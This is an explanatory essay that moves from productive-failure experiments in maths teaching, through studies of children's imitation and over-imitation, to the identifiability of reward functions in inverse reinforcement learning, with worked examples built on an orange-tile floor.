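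Loibl and colleagues report that when the teacher explained only the standard solution, it made no difference to students' understanding whether they attempted the problem before or after the explanation. Attempting it first helped only if the explanation also built on student solutions. Building on those solutions had a larger average effect (0.9 standard deviations) than attempting the problem first (0.6).

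Comparing their own measure with the expert's shows students what each part of the expert's method is for. A student who sees that adding up yearly changes gives different answers when the same scores come in a different order has a reason to measure from the mean. The standard solution alone includes that step but doesn't show which problem it solves.

### Experiments in which inventing didn't help

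In 2020, Loibl and colleagues tested whether contrasting cases could have the same effect without a teacher's comparison. They analysed the results of 181 Dutch students, mostly aged 14 or 15, who had 15 minutes for the footballer problem and 15 minutes for a short video about the mean absolute deviation. Half attempted the problem first and half watched the video first. Within each half, some students had contrasting cases, with players who differed in their range of scores, number of seasons played or distribution of scores. The rest had players with the same mean, range and number of seasons.

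| Order and type of data | Best attempt (out of 4) | Understanding (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem first, ordinary data | 0.42 | 1.43 |
| Problem first, contrasting cases | 0.26 | 1.25 |
| Video first, ordinary data | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| Video first, contrasting cases | 2.60 | 1.46 |

The contrasting cases didn't significantly improve students' attempts or their scores on the test afterwards. This conflicts with an earlier experiment by Loibl and Rummel, in which contrasting cases did improve students' attempts. Whether students watched the video before or after their own attempt made no clear difference to their understanding, but those who watched it first were better at calculating the measure.

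Loibl and colleagues suggest that students didn't use the contrasts because the instructions didn't ask them to. Students could have judged by eye which player was most consistent and then checked whether their method agreed. The clown worksheet made failure easier to notice, because a method that gave one company two scores visibly broke a rule. A poor measure of consistency still gives each footballer a number. The experiment also wasn't a very sensitive test of understanding. All the groups averaged less than 2 points out of 8, which suggests that the nine-minute video didn't teach them much.

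Students may not need to produce the failed attempts themselves. In *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction*, Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2021) had some students try a problem before a lesson, showed others only another student's failed solutions, and had a third group watch that student's whole attempt. Students who tried the problem did no better than those who saw the failed solutions, and they learned less from the lesson than those who watched the whole attempt. In a second experiment, reported in *Productive versus vicarious failure* (2022), the same researchers found that students' own attempts and another student's attempts prepared them equally well.

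A broader comparison had a similar result. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) combined 118 comparisons between problem solving before a lesson and either more guided problem solving or other sensemaking activities, and found no significant difference. Students do seem to need help interpreting mistakes, though. According to *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025), students learn more from examples containing errors when the error is explained to them or they are prompted to explain it themselves.

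### The overall effect

A meta-analysis of 53 studies found that trying a problem before the lesson, rather than after it, improved understanding and transfer by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). It made almost no difference to how well students carried out procedures (−0.03). *When Failure Prevails*, an April 2026 conference poster about teaching standard deviation, similarly reports that students who tried first did no better on the concepts they had been taught but did better on questions that required them to infer something new.

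In the meta-analysis, attempting the problem before the lesson had a larger advantage when the lesson built on students' solutions and when students had worked in groups. Having the lesson first was slightly better for children in second to fifth grade and for general skills such as designing a fair experiment. Younger children may know too little about the topic to make useful attempts.

These conditions are hard to separate because lessons that built on students' solutions often had other features of productive failure too, and those features were much more common in studies that didn't randomly assign students. The estimate of 0.36 is safer than the meta-analysis's other estimate, 0.87, which is corrected for publication bias using a method that includes only statistically significant results.

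### Learners whose solution already works

In most productive-failure experiments, students' own solutions are wrong or incomplete. The Dutch students who tried the footballer problem first included, on average, only 0.34 of the four parts of the standard measure in their best attempt. The lesson then gave them something their own solution lacked. They were like the pupil who got x = 14/3, for whom the correctness test already explains much of the teacher's solution.

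The clown experiments are an exception, because over 80% of the inventors' solutions were versions of the true formula. The experiments show that inventing can help students who succeed. But the formula these students heard afterwards was essentially the one they had found, so they had no difference between the two to explain.

Westermann and Rummel (2012), in *Delaying Instruction*, came closer to the case of a learner with a working method. They studied university students relearning mathematics and found that these students too could benefit from trying problems before the lesson. The students already knew some formal methods. However, Westermann and Rummel expected such students to produce standard but incomplete solutions, so the lesson could still fill a gap.

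Learners whose solution is complete have no failure to make them look for what is missing. They may also be less interested in the expert's version, since people tend to value what they have made themselves over equally good or better alternatives. Contrasting cases could still help by showing where two correct solutions give different results, although the Dutch experiment suggests that someone may have to direct learners to the difference.

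On the footballer problem, Loibl and colleagues gave full marks for both the mean absolute deviation and the standard deviation, which squares the distances from the mean, averages them and takes the square root. Suppose a student invents the standard deviation and then watches the video, in which the instructor calculates the mean absolute deviation. The need to stop positive and negative distances from cancelling out can't explain why the instructor chose the mean absolute deviation, because squaring does that too.

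An example with two players would show the student how the choice of measure matters. One scores 7, 7, 13 and 13 goals in four seasons, and the other scores 5, 10, 10 and 15. Both average 10. The second player looks more consistent by mean absolute deviation (2.5 versus 3), but the first looks more consistent by standard deviation (3 versus about 3.5), because squaring gives more weight to the second player's unusually good and bad seasons.

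The student still wouldn't know whether the instructor wanted to give those seasons less weight or had chosen the easier calculation for a class of 14-year-olds. The student could find out by seeing which measure the instructor uses when a computer does the arithmetic. An instructor who cared only about easy calculation would then have no reason to keep using the mean absolute deviation, while one who wanted unusual seasons to count for less would still prefer it.

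## Children copying a roundabout method when a simpler one works

An infant who sees an adult do something simple in a strange way can't easily tell why, just as the student can't easily tell why the instructor chose a particular measure. The adult may know something the infant doesn't, or may have had no choice. Psychologists have studied which strange methods children copy, and in a few of their experiments the children had already found a method that worked.

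### Lighting a lamp with the forehead

In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-old infants an adult who lit a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, and others saw her do it while her hands held a blanket around her. About 70% of the first group later touched the lamp with their own heads, compared with about 20% of the second, according to the Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* (2012).

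A hand is enough to light the lamp, and Gergely and colleagues argued that the infants took this into account. An adult whose hands are full has an obvious reason to use her head, but that reason doesn't apply to an infant whose hands are free. An adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have some other reason, so the method might be worth copying. They called this "rational imitation".

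The inference is sound under Bayes' rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an infant starts with a belief of 0.2 that using the forehead has some hidden advantage. An adult who knows of the advantage always uses her head. An adult who doesn't will use her head one time in twenty if her hands are free, and every time if they are full. Seeing an adult with free hands use her head raises the infant's belief to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 0.83. Seeing the adult with the blanket do so leaves it at 0.2, because she would have used her head whether or not she knew of an advantage.

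It is much less certain whether 14-month-olds reason like this. The two groups saw different things, and an adult wrapped in a blanket is an unusual sight that may have distracted the infants. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) tested this possibility in *Rethinking 'rational imitation' in 14-month-old infants* by repeating the experiment and adding two new versions. When they put two red smiley faces on the table before the free-handed adult used her head, copying dropped considerably. When they gave the infants five minutes to get used to the adult in the blanket, copying rose to around 70%.

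Rational imitation predicts the opposite. The infants who had five minutes with the blanket had more time to notice that the adult's hands were busy, so they should have copied less, if anything. Beisert and colleagues concluded that ideas about rational action don't play a key role in what infants of this age choose to copy. Their results remove the main evidence for the original claim, since a distraction can produce the difference and familiarity can eliminate it. But they don't show that infants never notice why an adult's hands are busy, since an infant might notice and copy the adult anyway.

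Gergely had meanwhile developed a different explanation with Gergely Csibra. In 2006 they suggested that infants treat eye contact, a special tone of voice and exaggerated movements as signs that an adult is teaching them something. Williamson, Meltzoff and Markman (2008), in *Prior Experiences and Perceived Efficacy Influence 3-Year-Olds’ Imitation*, describe how this would apply to the lamp. The infant would see no practical reason for the odd action, and so would assume that the adult wants to teach the action itself.

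Király, Csibra and Gergely tested this in a 2013 paper and found that 14-month-olds repeated an unfamiliar, inefficient action only if the adult had communicated with them while demonstrating it. This explains why infants would copy a method worse than their own, which the 2002 argument had left rather vague. It doesn't fully answer Beisert and colleagues, though, because an adult who makes eye contact may also hold an infant's attention better.

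### Extra actions on a puzzle box

Older children copy actions that visibly do nothing. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten had an adult perform a useless action on a puzzle box before taking out a reward. Three- and four-year-olds usually copied the useless action, even when the box was transparent. Chimpanzees left it out when they could see that it wasn't needed. In 2007, Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil named this behaviour "over-imitation" and found that children kept doing it under time pressure.

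Adults also copy unnecessary steps. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues put a transparent puzzle box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a researcher posing as another visitor slid a bolt off the top of the box and poked a stick into the hole underneath, where it only hit a false ceiling. She then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a card. Of the 100 people who watched her and then got the card out themselves, 84 performed at least some of the useless steps with the bolt and the hole, compared with 18 of 121 visitors who hadn't seen her. Adults copied about as much as children.

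Researchers have several explanations for this, which differ in what should make people stop copying:

| Why someone copies the extra actions | What should reduce the copying |
|---|---|
| They believe the actions help to release the reward | Seeing the reward come out without them |
| They think this is how people are supposed to use the box | Treating the box as a practical problem, not a custom |
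| They want to be like the demonstrator or to be liked | The demonstrator leaving the room or being unpleasant |
| They trust that the demonstrator knows more | The demonstrator admitting ignorance |

Lyons and colleagues favoured the explanation that children are mistaken about causes, proposing that they automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as necessary. This fits the finding that children copy actions on the box much more than actions such as clapping, which couldn't plausibly open anything. It also fits the zoo study, where visitors copied even though nobody had asked them to and the demonstrator had moved out of sight.

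The zoo result is harder to explain by a wish to be liked, but that wish does affect copying in other settings. Buttelmann (2013) cites an experiment in which children copied more closely when they wanted to get on with others. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, describe another in which four- and five-year-olds saw one adult open a box efficiently and another open it inefficiently. The children were more likely to use the inefficient method if the adult who had shown it was in the room, and the efficient one if they were alone. Because their choice of method depended on who was there, they can't have been copying only because they misunderstood the box.

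Some evidence suggests that children copy unnecessary actions because they see them as social norms. Rizvanović and colleagues report that three- to six-year-olds copied more of these actions when an adult described them as a convention. Ben Kenward found in 2012 that preschoolers who over-imitated also tried to make someone else perform the unnecessary actions, which would be odd if they were only trying to please the demonstrator. A norm could also explain some of the copying at the zoo, where visitors may have thought the bolt and the stick were part of the game.

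However, Rizvanović and colleagues' own experiment didn't support one prediction of this account. They expected children to copy a useless action more after seeing two people perform it together, because shared actions look more like conventions. The 101 children copied the action at similar rates whether one person or two had demonstrated it. With about 25 children in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

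Trust in the demonstrator affects copying from an early age. Zmyj (2010) reports that 14-month-olds copied a new action more often from an adult who had previously been reliable. In 2011 Daphna Buchsbaum and colleagues had preschoolers watch an adult repeatedly perform short sequences of actions on a toy. The pattern of successes and failures suggested that only some of the actions were needed. Children were more likely to copy the whole sequence when the adult acted as a teacher who knew the toy than when she said she didn't know how it worked.

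That is a sensible response, because a teacher who knows the toy is less likely than someone guessing to include a useless step by accident. Formal models of deliberate teaching rely on a similar inference. But the adult's knowledge and her wish to teach changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered more. Neither can be essential for over-imitation, since the people at the zoo copied someone they thought was an ordinary visitor.

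### When children learn that there is a shorter way

*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) suggests that children copy in two ways. Pressing a button or pushing a lever looks like the normal way to operate a box, so children copy it quickly without asking what it is for. A more unusual action, such as clapping, makes them stop and think, and so does finding out that the problem has more than one solution. They may then drop the extra actions or keep them for social reasons.

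To test this, Schleihauf and Hoehl first gave five-year-olds a reason to like one adult and dislike another. While everyone was colouring pictures, one adult tore up a third adult's picture, and the other comforted her and gave her a new one. The children then watched one of the first two adults get a marble out of a transparent box. She clapped, pushed a lever back and forth, tapped a magnetic rod against her palm, pressed a button with the rod, and used the rod to lift out the marble. Only the last step was necessary. Each child took a turn, watched the other adult lift out a marble directly, and then took a second turn. The children were alone for both turns, and the adults told them to do it however they liked.

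| Who demonstrated | Extra actions on first turn (out of 4) | Extra actions on second turn (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind adult showed the long way, unkind adult the short way | 2.14 | 1.21 |
| Unkind adult showed the long way, kind adult the short way | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| Nobody | 0.60 | – |

Children copied the unkind adult well above the level of those who had seen no demonstration, so they don't need to like a demonstrator to copy. They copied much less after seeing the short way. The average of 0.60 among children who had seen no demonstration came mostly from pushing the lever, which half of them did unprompted.

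Schleihauf and Hoehl also predicted that children would be more likely to stick with the long way if the kind adult had shown it. They point out that only the children in that group still performed clearly more extra actions on the second turn than children who had seen no demonstration. But the other group may have narrowly missed the threshold for significance. When Schleihauf and Hoehl compared the two groups directly, they found no significant difference in the number of extra actions on the second turn or in how much that number had dropped. The experiment is therefore good evidence that children reconsider when they see a shorter way, but only weak evidence that they then take into account whom they like.

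All the children had learned the long way from someone else and copied it on their first turn, so that turn doesn't show what they would have done with a working method of their own.

### Children who already had a method

Williamson and colleagues had 24 three-year-olds try a task themselves before watching an adult do it. Each child opened a drawer to get a toy. For half of the children, the researchers had secretly jammed the drawer with putty, so that it opened only with effort. An adult then pressed a button on the front of a second drawer, which had no effect, and slid the drawer open easily. The child then opened a third drawer, which was never jammed. In a second task, the children first moved a toy car that was either easy or hard to move, and the adult then pushed a car along a track with two fingers.

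Children who had struggled copied the adult's technique on 54% of trials, compared with 17% for those who had found the task easy. The second group had already used the technique on 13% of trials before seeing the adult, so the demonstration hardly changed what they did. A child who has struggled with a drawer and then sees an adult open one easily has reason to think the button might explain the difference, but a child whose drawer opened at once has no such difference to explain.

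Children who don't copy a technique can still learn it. In another experiment, Williamson and colleagues again gave children an easy start and showed them the adult's technique, but then made the children's own method stop working. The children remembered the adult's technique and used it. Like the pupils who understood a shortcut but went on distributing, they had known a method they didn't at first use.

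Children may also copy an unnecessary step more often after watching someone else struggle. Williamson and Meltzoff (2011), in *Own and others’ prior experiences influence children’s imitation of causal acts*, repeated the test with 80 three-year-olds, using drawers and boxes with useless switches. Children who had struggled to open the first container themselves copied the adult's extra action an average of 1.10 times out of 2, compared with 0.40 for those who had opened it easily. Other children watched a different adult open the first container. They copied the extra action an average of 1.45 times if that adult had struggled and 0.95 times if she hadn't, although this difference could be due to chance.

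Overall, the children who had only watched copied more than those who had opened a container themselves. Williamson and Meltzoff suggest that success may have made children less inclined to copy. Alternatively, the children who saw two adults use different methods may have thought that the second was correcting the first, as a pupil might mistake a teacher's shortcut for a correction.

The struggling children in these experiments had a solution, but not a very good one. *Copy me or copy you?* (Wood, Kendal and Flynn, 2013) describes an experiment with five-year-olds that more closely matches the case of the pupil who distributes correctly. A transparent box held a sticker in a capsule on its upper level. A child could drop the capsule to the lower level by pushing a sweeper or pulling out a drawer, then open a door to get it. Of the 104 children who saw no demonstration, 74 found a solution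 and repeated their success. Of these, 43 used the drawer first and 31 the sweeper, so neither was the obvious choice.

Next, 32 of the successful children watched a puppet called Pip, operated by the researcher, use whichever mechanism they hadn't used. After the capsule dropped, Pip moved the mechanism back and forth five more times for no reason. Some children noticed something strange. One asked, "Silly Pip, why is Pip doing silly things?" and another accused Pip of cheating by using the other mechanism.

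On their next attempt, 24 of the 32 children used Pip's mechanism. Only three of 31 children switched after either seeing nothing new or seeing Pip use the mechanism they already knew, so the demonstration was clearly responsible. But most children didn't abandon their own solution, as 19 of the 32 used both mechanisms over two attempts. Wood and colleagues conclude that the children saw Pip's solution as an alternative rather than a correction.

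The children were more selective about the extra movements. Of the 24 who used Pip's mechanism, 12 also made at least one extra movement, usually only one of the five. This slightly overstates the copying, because about a quarter of the children had made such a movement before they saw Pip, mostly by putting the mechanism back where it started. Wood and colleagues think these children were tidying up. Over the two attempts, children who had found their own solution made fewer extra movements than children who had started by watching Pip.

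This helps to explain why the children in Wood and colleagues' study copied much more readily than the three-year-olds who had an easy start with the drawers. The younger children saw an adult add an action to a method they already knew, and they mostly ignored the added action. The five-year-olds saw a different way to release the capsule, which was worth trying even though they didn't need it. When Pip used a child's own mechanism and added the extra movements, only 6 of 21 children adopted an extra movement they hadn't made before. The experiments differ in other ways, including the children's ages, so the comparison is only suggestive.

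It is also evidence that mistaken beliefs about cause and effect don't fully explain over-imitation. Those six children had already released the capsule without any extra movements, so they had good evidence that the movements weren't needed. Wood and colleagues think such children were more likely to be copying what looked purposeful or proper, or sharing an activity with Pip.

### Combining methods and going back to the first one

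Wood and colleagues later made a box with a third mechanism, a lever, which children could use alone or with the others. In *Does a peer-model's task proficiency influence children's solution choice and innovation?* (Wood, Kendal and Flynn, 2015), 21 children aged four to six found one solution and then watched videos of two classmates using the other two. On their next attempt, 15 used a classmate's solution, two used their own, and four combined their own mechanism with a classmate's, a combination nobody had shown them. Among the children who watched the videos before trying the box, all 18 who succeeded copied one of the classmates on their first attempt.

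For other children, one classmate used the solution the child had already found and the other used a new one. The researchers had picked one classmate who was good at this sort of task and one who was less good. When the better classmate used the child's own solution, 12 of 21 children stuck with it on their next attempt. When the less able classmate used it and the better one used a new solution, 5 of 20 did. The difference was just short of statistical significance on that first attempt, but it was significant over all six attempts.

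So children seem to consider a demonstrator's ability when judging whether their own solution is good enough. But when both classmates showed something new, children didn't prefer the better classmate's solution. Wood and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator's identity matters less when both solutions visibly work. Children may also not have known which classmate was better, since their ratings of one another were inconsistent.

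Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, studied what children do when they learn one solution and then see a much faster one. An adult taught 103 three- to five-year-olds to get a token out of a box by lifting four lids and nudging the token from one end to the other, which took children about 34 seconds. The adult then showed them how to get the token out through a door right next to it, which took other children about 12 seconds.

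Of the 103 children, 72 used the door at some point, but 61 of those 72 later went back to the slow method at least once. Another 64 children learned the fast method first. Most of them tried the slow one when they saw it, and nearly all of those who did went back to the fast one. On the last attempt that both groups had, the children who had tried both methods returned to their first method at almost the same rate, 83% in the slow-first group and 80% in the fast-first group.

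Efficiency can't explain why both groups went back. Davis and colleagues interpret the behavior as a mixture of curiosity about new methods and loyalty to the first one learned. But on that last attempt the researchers replaced the token with a piece of cork, which may have encouraged some children to experiment again. The children had also learned both methods from an adult, so the result doesn't show how loyal children are to a method they discover on their own.

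### Whether the children looked for a reason

The five-year-olds who watched Pip had no good way to work out why Pip used the other mechanism, because Pip had no reason to prefer it. The researchers had Pip use whichever mechanism the child hadn't used. Trying both was a good way to learn about the box, and the children probably couldn't have learned much else from the demonstration. The experiment can't show whether they would have worked out the reason for Pip's choice if there had been one.

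A researcher could test this by making the sweeper noisy and the drawer quiet. Pip would use the drawer when a doll was asleep nearby and the sweeper when it was awake. Both mechanisms would still release the capsule every time. The child would then get a new box with two unfamiliar mechanisms, one noisy and one quiet, and try each before the doll went to sleep again. A child who had only learned when to use the drawer would have nothing to copy, but a child who had understood Pip's reason would choose the quiet mechanism. Some children might do that anyway, so the researcher would also need to test a group who had never watched the puppet.

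## Inferring a reward from one of two equally good routes

Pip had no reason to prefer one mechanism, so the children could not have discovered such a reason. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually assume instead that the person they observe has an aim, and ask how much of it a learner can work out. A small invented example shows how to calculate this and where the calculation stops helping.

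### An orange tile

A floor of square tiles lies between a start and a goal. All the tiles are grey except for one orange tile. A route is correct if it reaches the goal in the fewest possible steps. Routes A and B are both correct, and only A crosses the orange tile. The learner would take B, but the expert takes A.

The learner considers three explanations: crossing orange is worth +1, 0 or −1 to the expert. Each starts with a probability of one third. To use Bayes' rule, the learner also has to say how likely the expert would be to take A under each explanation. A common answer is the Boltzmann choice rule, which makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its reward:

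P(route) ∝ exp(reward of the route / T).

The temperature T sets how random the expert's choices are. The expert nearly always takes the better route when T is close to zero, and takes each route about half the time when T is very large. Here T is 1, and whatever the two routes have in common cancels out, so an expert who values orange at w takes A with probability eʷ/(eʷ + 1).

| Explanation | Chance of taking A | After one demonstration | After five | After five, with habit on the list |
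|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange is worth +1 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.865 | 0.17 |
| Orange is worth 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.129 | 0.03 |
| Orange is worth −1 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.006 | under 0.01 |
| The expert always takes A from habit | 1 | – | – | 0.81 |

The learner can't conclude much from one demonstration, because even an expert who dislikes orange sometimes takes A. After five, a liking for orange looks very likely. But the last column adds a fourth explanation, equally probable at the start, that the expert always takes A from habit. Habit then becomes by far the most probable explanation, because an expert with a mild liking for orange should have taken B about one time in four.

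That result depends heavily on the temperature. At T = 0.2, an expert who likes orange takes A more than 99% of the time. After five demonstrations, habit and a liking for orange are almost equally probable, at 0.50 and 0.48, and more demonstrations on the same floor would do very little to distinguish them.

Moving the orange tile to route B would distinguish habit from a liking for orange. An expert with the habit will still take A, while one who likes orange will probably switch. If the expert switches, the probability of habit falls from 0.81 to zero and the probability of liking orange rises to 0.91. If the expert takes A again, the probability of habit rises to 0.93. The rest of the floor should stay the same, since the expert may have chosen A for its view of the garden.

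The list of explanations also affects what the learner should do next. Suppose the learner is a robot running errands for the expert on a new floor, where the only orange tile is two steps out of the way and each step reduces the reward by 0.2. If the list leaves out habit, the robot estimates after five demonstrations that orange is worth 0.86 to the expert on average, so the detour seems worthwhile. If the list includes habit, the average is only 0.17 (assuming that a habit gives no evidence about whether the expert likes orange), and the robot should go straight to the goal.

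### Choosing among rewards that fit

In the general version of this problem, the expert moves between states, such as tiles, by choosing actions. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps away has γᵗ times its full value. The learner knows γ and how likely each action is to lead to each state, and lacks only the reward function.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition. A reward function R explains a policy π if, for every action a,

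(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The matrix P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states when the expert follows the policy, and P_a contains those for when the expert takes action a. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each state under the policy. The inequality therefore means that the expert could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy.

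A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because it makes the left-hand side zero too. Any behaviour is optimal under such a reward. Amin and Singh point out that observing a perfect expert, even in many environments, never rules out a zero reward. On the orange floor, a perfect expert who always takes A could value orange at zero or at any positive number.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the largest margin, minus a penalty for large rewards. If the value of orange, w, is the only unknown and can't exceed 1, the margin is w and the penalty is λw, where the researcher chooses λ. The method gives w = 1 if λ is below 1 and w = 0 if λ is above 1. The demonstration rules out a dislike of orange, but whether the method infers liking or indifference depends on the researcher's choice of λ.

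Later maximum-margin methods also look for a reward function that clearly separates the demonstrations from the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this works badly when no such function exists, which is common when people are inconsistent. For example, if an expert takes A four times and B once, no value of w can make each route better than the other.

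Ziebart and colleagues instead apply the Boltzmann rule to whole routes. They choose rewards so that the predicted routes have the same features, on average, as the demonstrated ones. The expert who took A four times out of five crossed 0.8 orange tiles per trip, so the probability of A must be 0.8, which gives w = ln 4, or about 1.39. Many probability distributions match the averages, and the method is called "maximum entropy" because it uses the most evenly spread one, which adds no preferences beyond those the features require. If the expert had taken A all five times, however, no finite w would match, and the estimate would grow without limit unless the researcher added a penalty or a prior.

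How much a learner infers from a choice also depends on whether it applies the rule to whole routes or to one move at a time. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The rule gives each route a probability of one third when applied to whole routes, but one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the others when applied move by move. If the orange tile were on the separate route, a learner applying the rule move by move would therefore see the choice of that route as weaker evidence of a liking for orange.

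Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, who often have several reasonable routes to the same place. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On held-out trips, the method's predicted route matched the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for a prediction of the fastest route. This suggests that drivers cared about more than speed. But the method would assign left turns a low reward whether a driver avoided them because they are dangerous or out of habit.

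For some purposes, the learner doesn't need to identify the expert's reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can perform almost as well as the expert, as measured by that unknown function, without recovering it. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, two policies with the same average features earn the same reward whatever the weights are. A learner that copies route A will therefore do as well as the expert on that floor, but it still won't know what to do when the tile moves.

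### Rewards that cancel out

Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. In 1999, Ng and colleagues described the most important kind in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping, and it leaves the best policies unchanged. For example, suppose the orange tile has a potential of 1, every other tile has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. Stepping onto orange adds 0.9 to the reward, and stepping off it subtracts 1. The subtraction comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.9, and the two cancel. An expert with this reward function would behave exactly like one who doesn't care about orange.

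On any route, the expert gains a tile's potential on entering and loses it on leaving, so all routes from the same start to the same goal change in value by the same amount. A plain bonus of 1 for stepping onto the orange tile, by contrast, could tempt the expert to step on and off it forever. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve optimal behavior without further assumptions about the environment.

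*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses a similar idea in one of its proofs, and it applies to any grid where the expert has to move up, down, left or right on every turn. If the tiles are coloured like a chessboard, an expert who gains 1 on every black tile and loses 1 on every white one would choose the same routes as an expert who doesn't care about colour, leaving discounting aside. This is because every route alternates between the colours, and a detour adds equal numbers of each. Letting the expert stay still for a turn would reveal the difference, because someone who gained from black tiles would have a reason to wait on one.

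### What different observations leave open

How much the learner can find out depends on what the learner observes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions a learner could never tell apart, even with unlimited data from one environment. Their results include these:

| What the learner observes | What remains unknown | Example on the orange floor |
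|---|---|---|
| Every action that would be best in each state | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best | Whether orange is worth 0.1 or 100 |
| How often an expert who follows the Boltzmann rule takes each action | Potential shaping, and changes that keep each action's average reward the same | Whether the expert is indifferent to orange, or likes stepping onto it and equally dislikes stepping off |
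| The total reward of each complete route | Shaping that adds nothing to a route's total, and the rewards of steps the expert can't reach | How a route's total divides among its tiles |

(They also cover comparisons between pairs of routes, where the ambiguity depends on how a person's judgements vary.)

An expert who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. A perfect expert always takes A, whether orange is worth 0.1 or 100. An expert who follows the Boltzmann rule with T = 1 takes A about 52% of the time when orange is worth 0.1 and almost always when it is worth 100. But the learner must know the temperature T to measure the strength of the preference this way, because doubling both w and T leaves the probabilities unchanged.

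Skalse and colleagues explain that ambiguity is harmless when all the remaining reward functions lead to the same decision. This is usually the case when the learner only has to find the best route across the same floor. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier work aimed only to copy good behaviour in environments where the learner had already observed the expert.

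The ambiguity can matter in a new environment. Suppose one step on the floor is slippery, and takes the expert to an orange tile half the time and a grey one the other half. The step is worth 1 on average whether the reward is 2 for orange and 0 for grey, 1 for each, or 0 for orange and 2 for grey, so all three rewards lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where the step always ends on orange, it would be worth 2, 1 or 0 respectively.

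Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the effects of an action change, a reward function that fits all the earlier observations can give that action any value in the new environment. The result assumes that the reward for a step can depend freely on where the step starts and ends. A learner who can instead assume that orange is worth the same however the expert reaches it could use evidence from the rest of the floor.

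### Watching the expert in several environments

Amin and Singh give an example much like the orange floor. A person in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x, and the path happens to pass through a square y. The person may want only x, or may also get a smaller reward from y. The researchers then move the walls. In one new maze, the person's route shows that y is worth something too. In another, the person goes to y when it is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, so the learner can also compare how much the two squares are worth.

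Amin and Singh distinguish this kind of ambiguity, which more experiments can reduce, from differences that don't affect behaviour in any environment. In their setting, someone with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves the same as someone with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets of rewards differ only in their units and starting point.

A learner that could design any environment would need only a few to infer the expert's reward. It would first find the expert's favourite and least favourite tiles and set their values to 1 and 0. For every other tile, the expert would choose between staying there and taking a gamble between those two. If a tile is worth 0.3, the expert would accept a gamble with a 50% chance of the favourite tile but refuse one with a 25% chance, so the learner would know that the value is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each choice halves the range, so ten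 are enough to find a value to within about a thousandth, and the learner can test all the tiles at once.

Real experimenters can't rearrange the world so freely, so Amin and Singh also tried a version in which they could only add or remove walls. They simulated an agent on a 10 × 10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged at least one square's value by more than 5. Their own method uses a series of mazes, choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

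Cao and colleagues asked what a second environment adds when the expert follows a version of the Boltzmann rule. For an expert in one environment, they show that every reward function that fits has the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)v(s′).

Here π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, λ acts as the temperature, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and the sum is over all states s′. The function v gives the total future value of each state, and the learner can choose it freely. For each choice of v, exactly one reward function produces the observed behaviour.

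A floor with 25 tiles and four moves from each tile has 100 rewards to find, but one expert's move probabilities give the learner only 75 independent numbers, because the four probabilities at each tile add up to 1. That leaves one unknown per tile, so one expert isn't enough to determine the reward function. A second expert with the same reward function, but in a different environment or with a different discount factor, adds another 25 unknowns. But the learner can now set the two experts' formulas for the reward f equal to each other, which gives 100 equations for 50 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward function, except for a constant added to every reward, as long as the environments differ enough.

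The shaped orange tile shows how a different discount factor can help. With γ = 0.9, the loss of 1 for stepping off orange is discounted to 0.9, which cancels the gain of 0.9 for stepping on. With γ = 0.5, the gain is still 0.9 but the loss is discounted to 0.5, leaving a net gain of 0.4. An expert with this lower discount factor would prefer route A, while an expert who was truly indifferent to orange would still have no preference.

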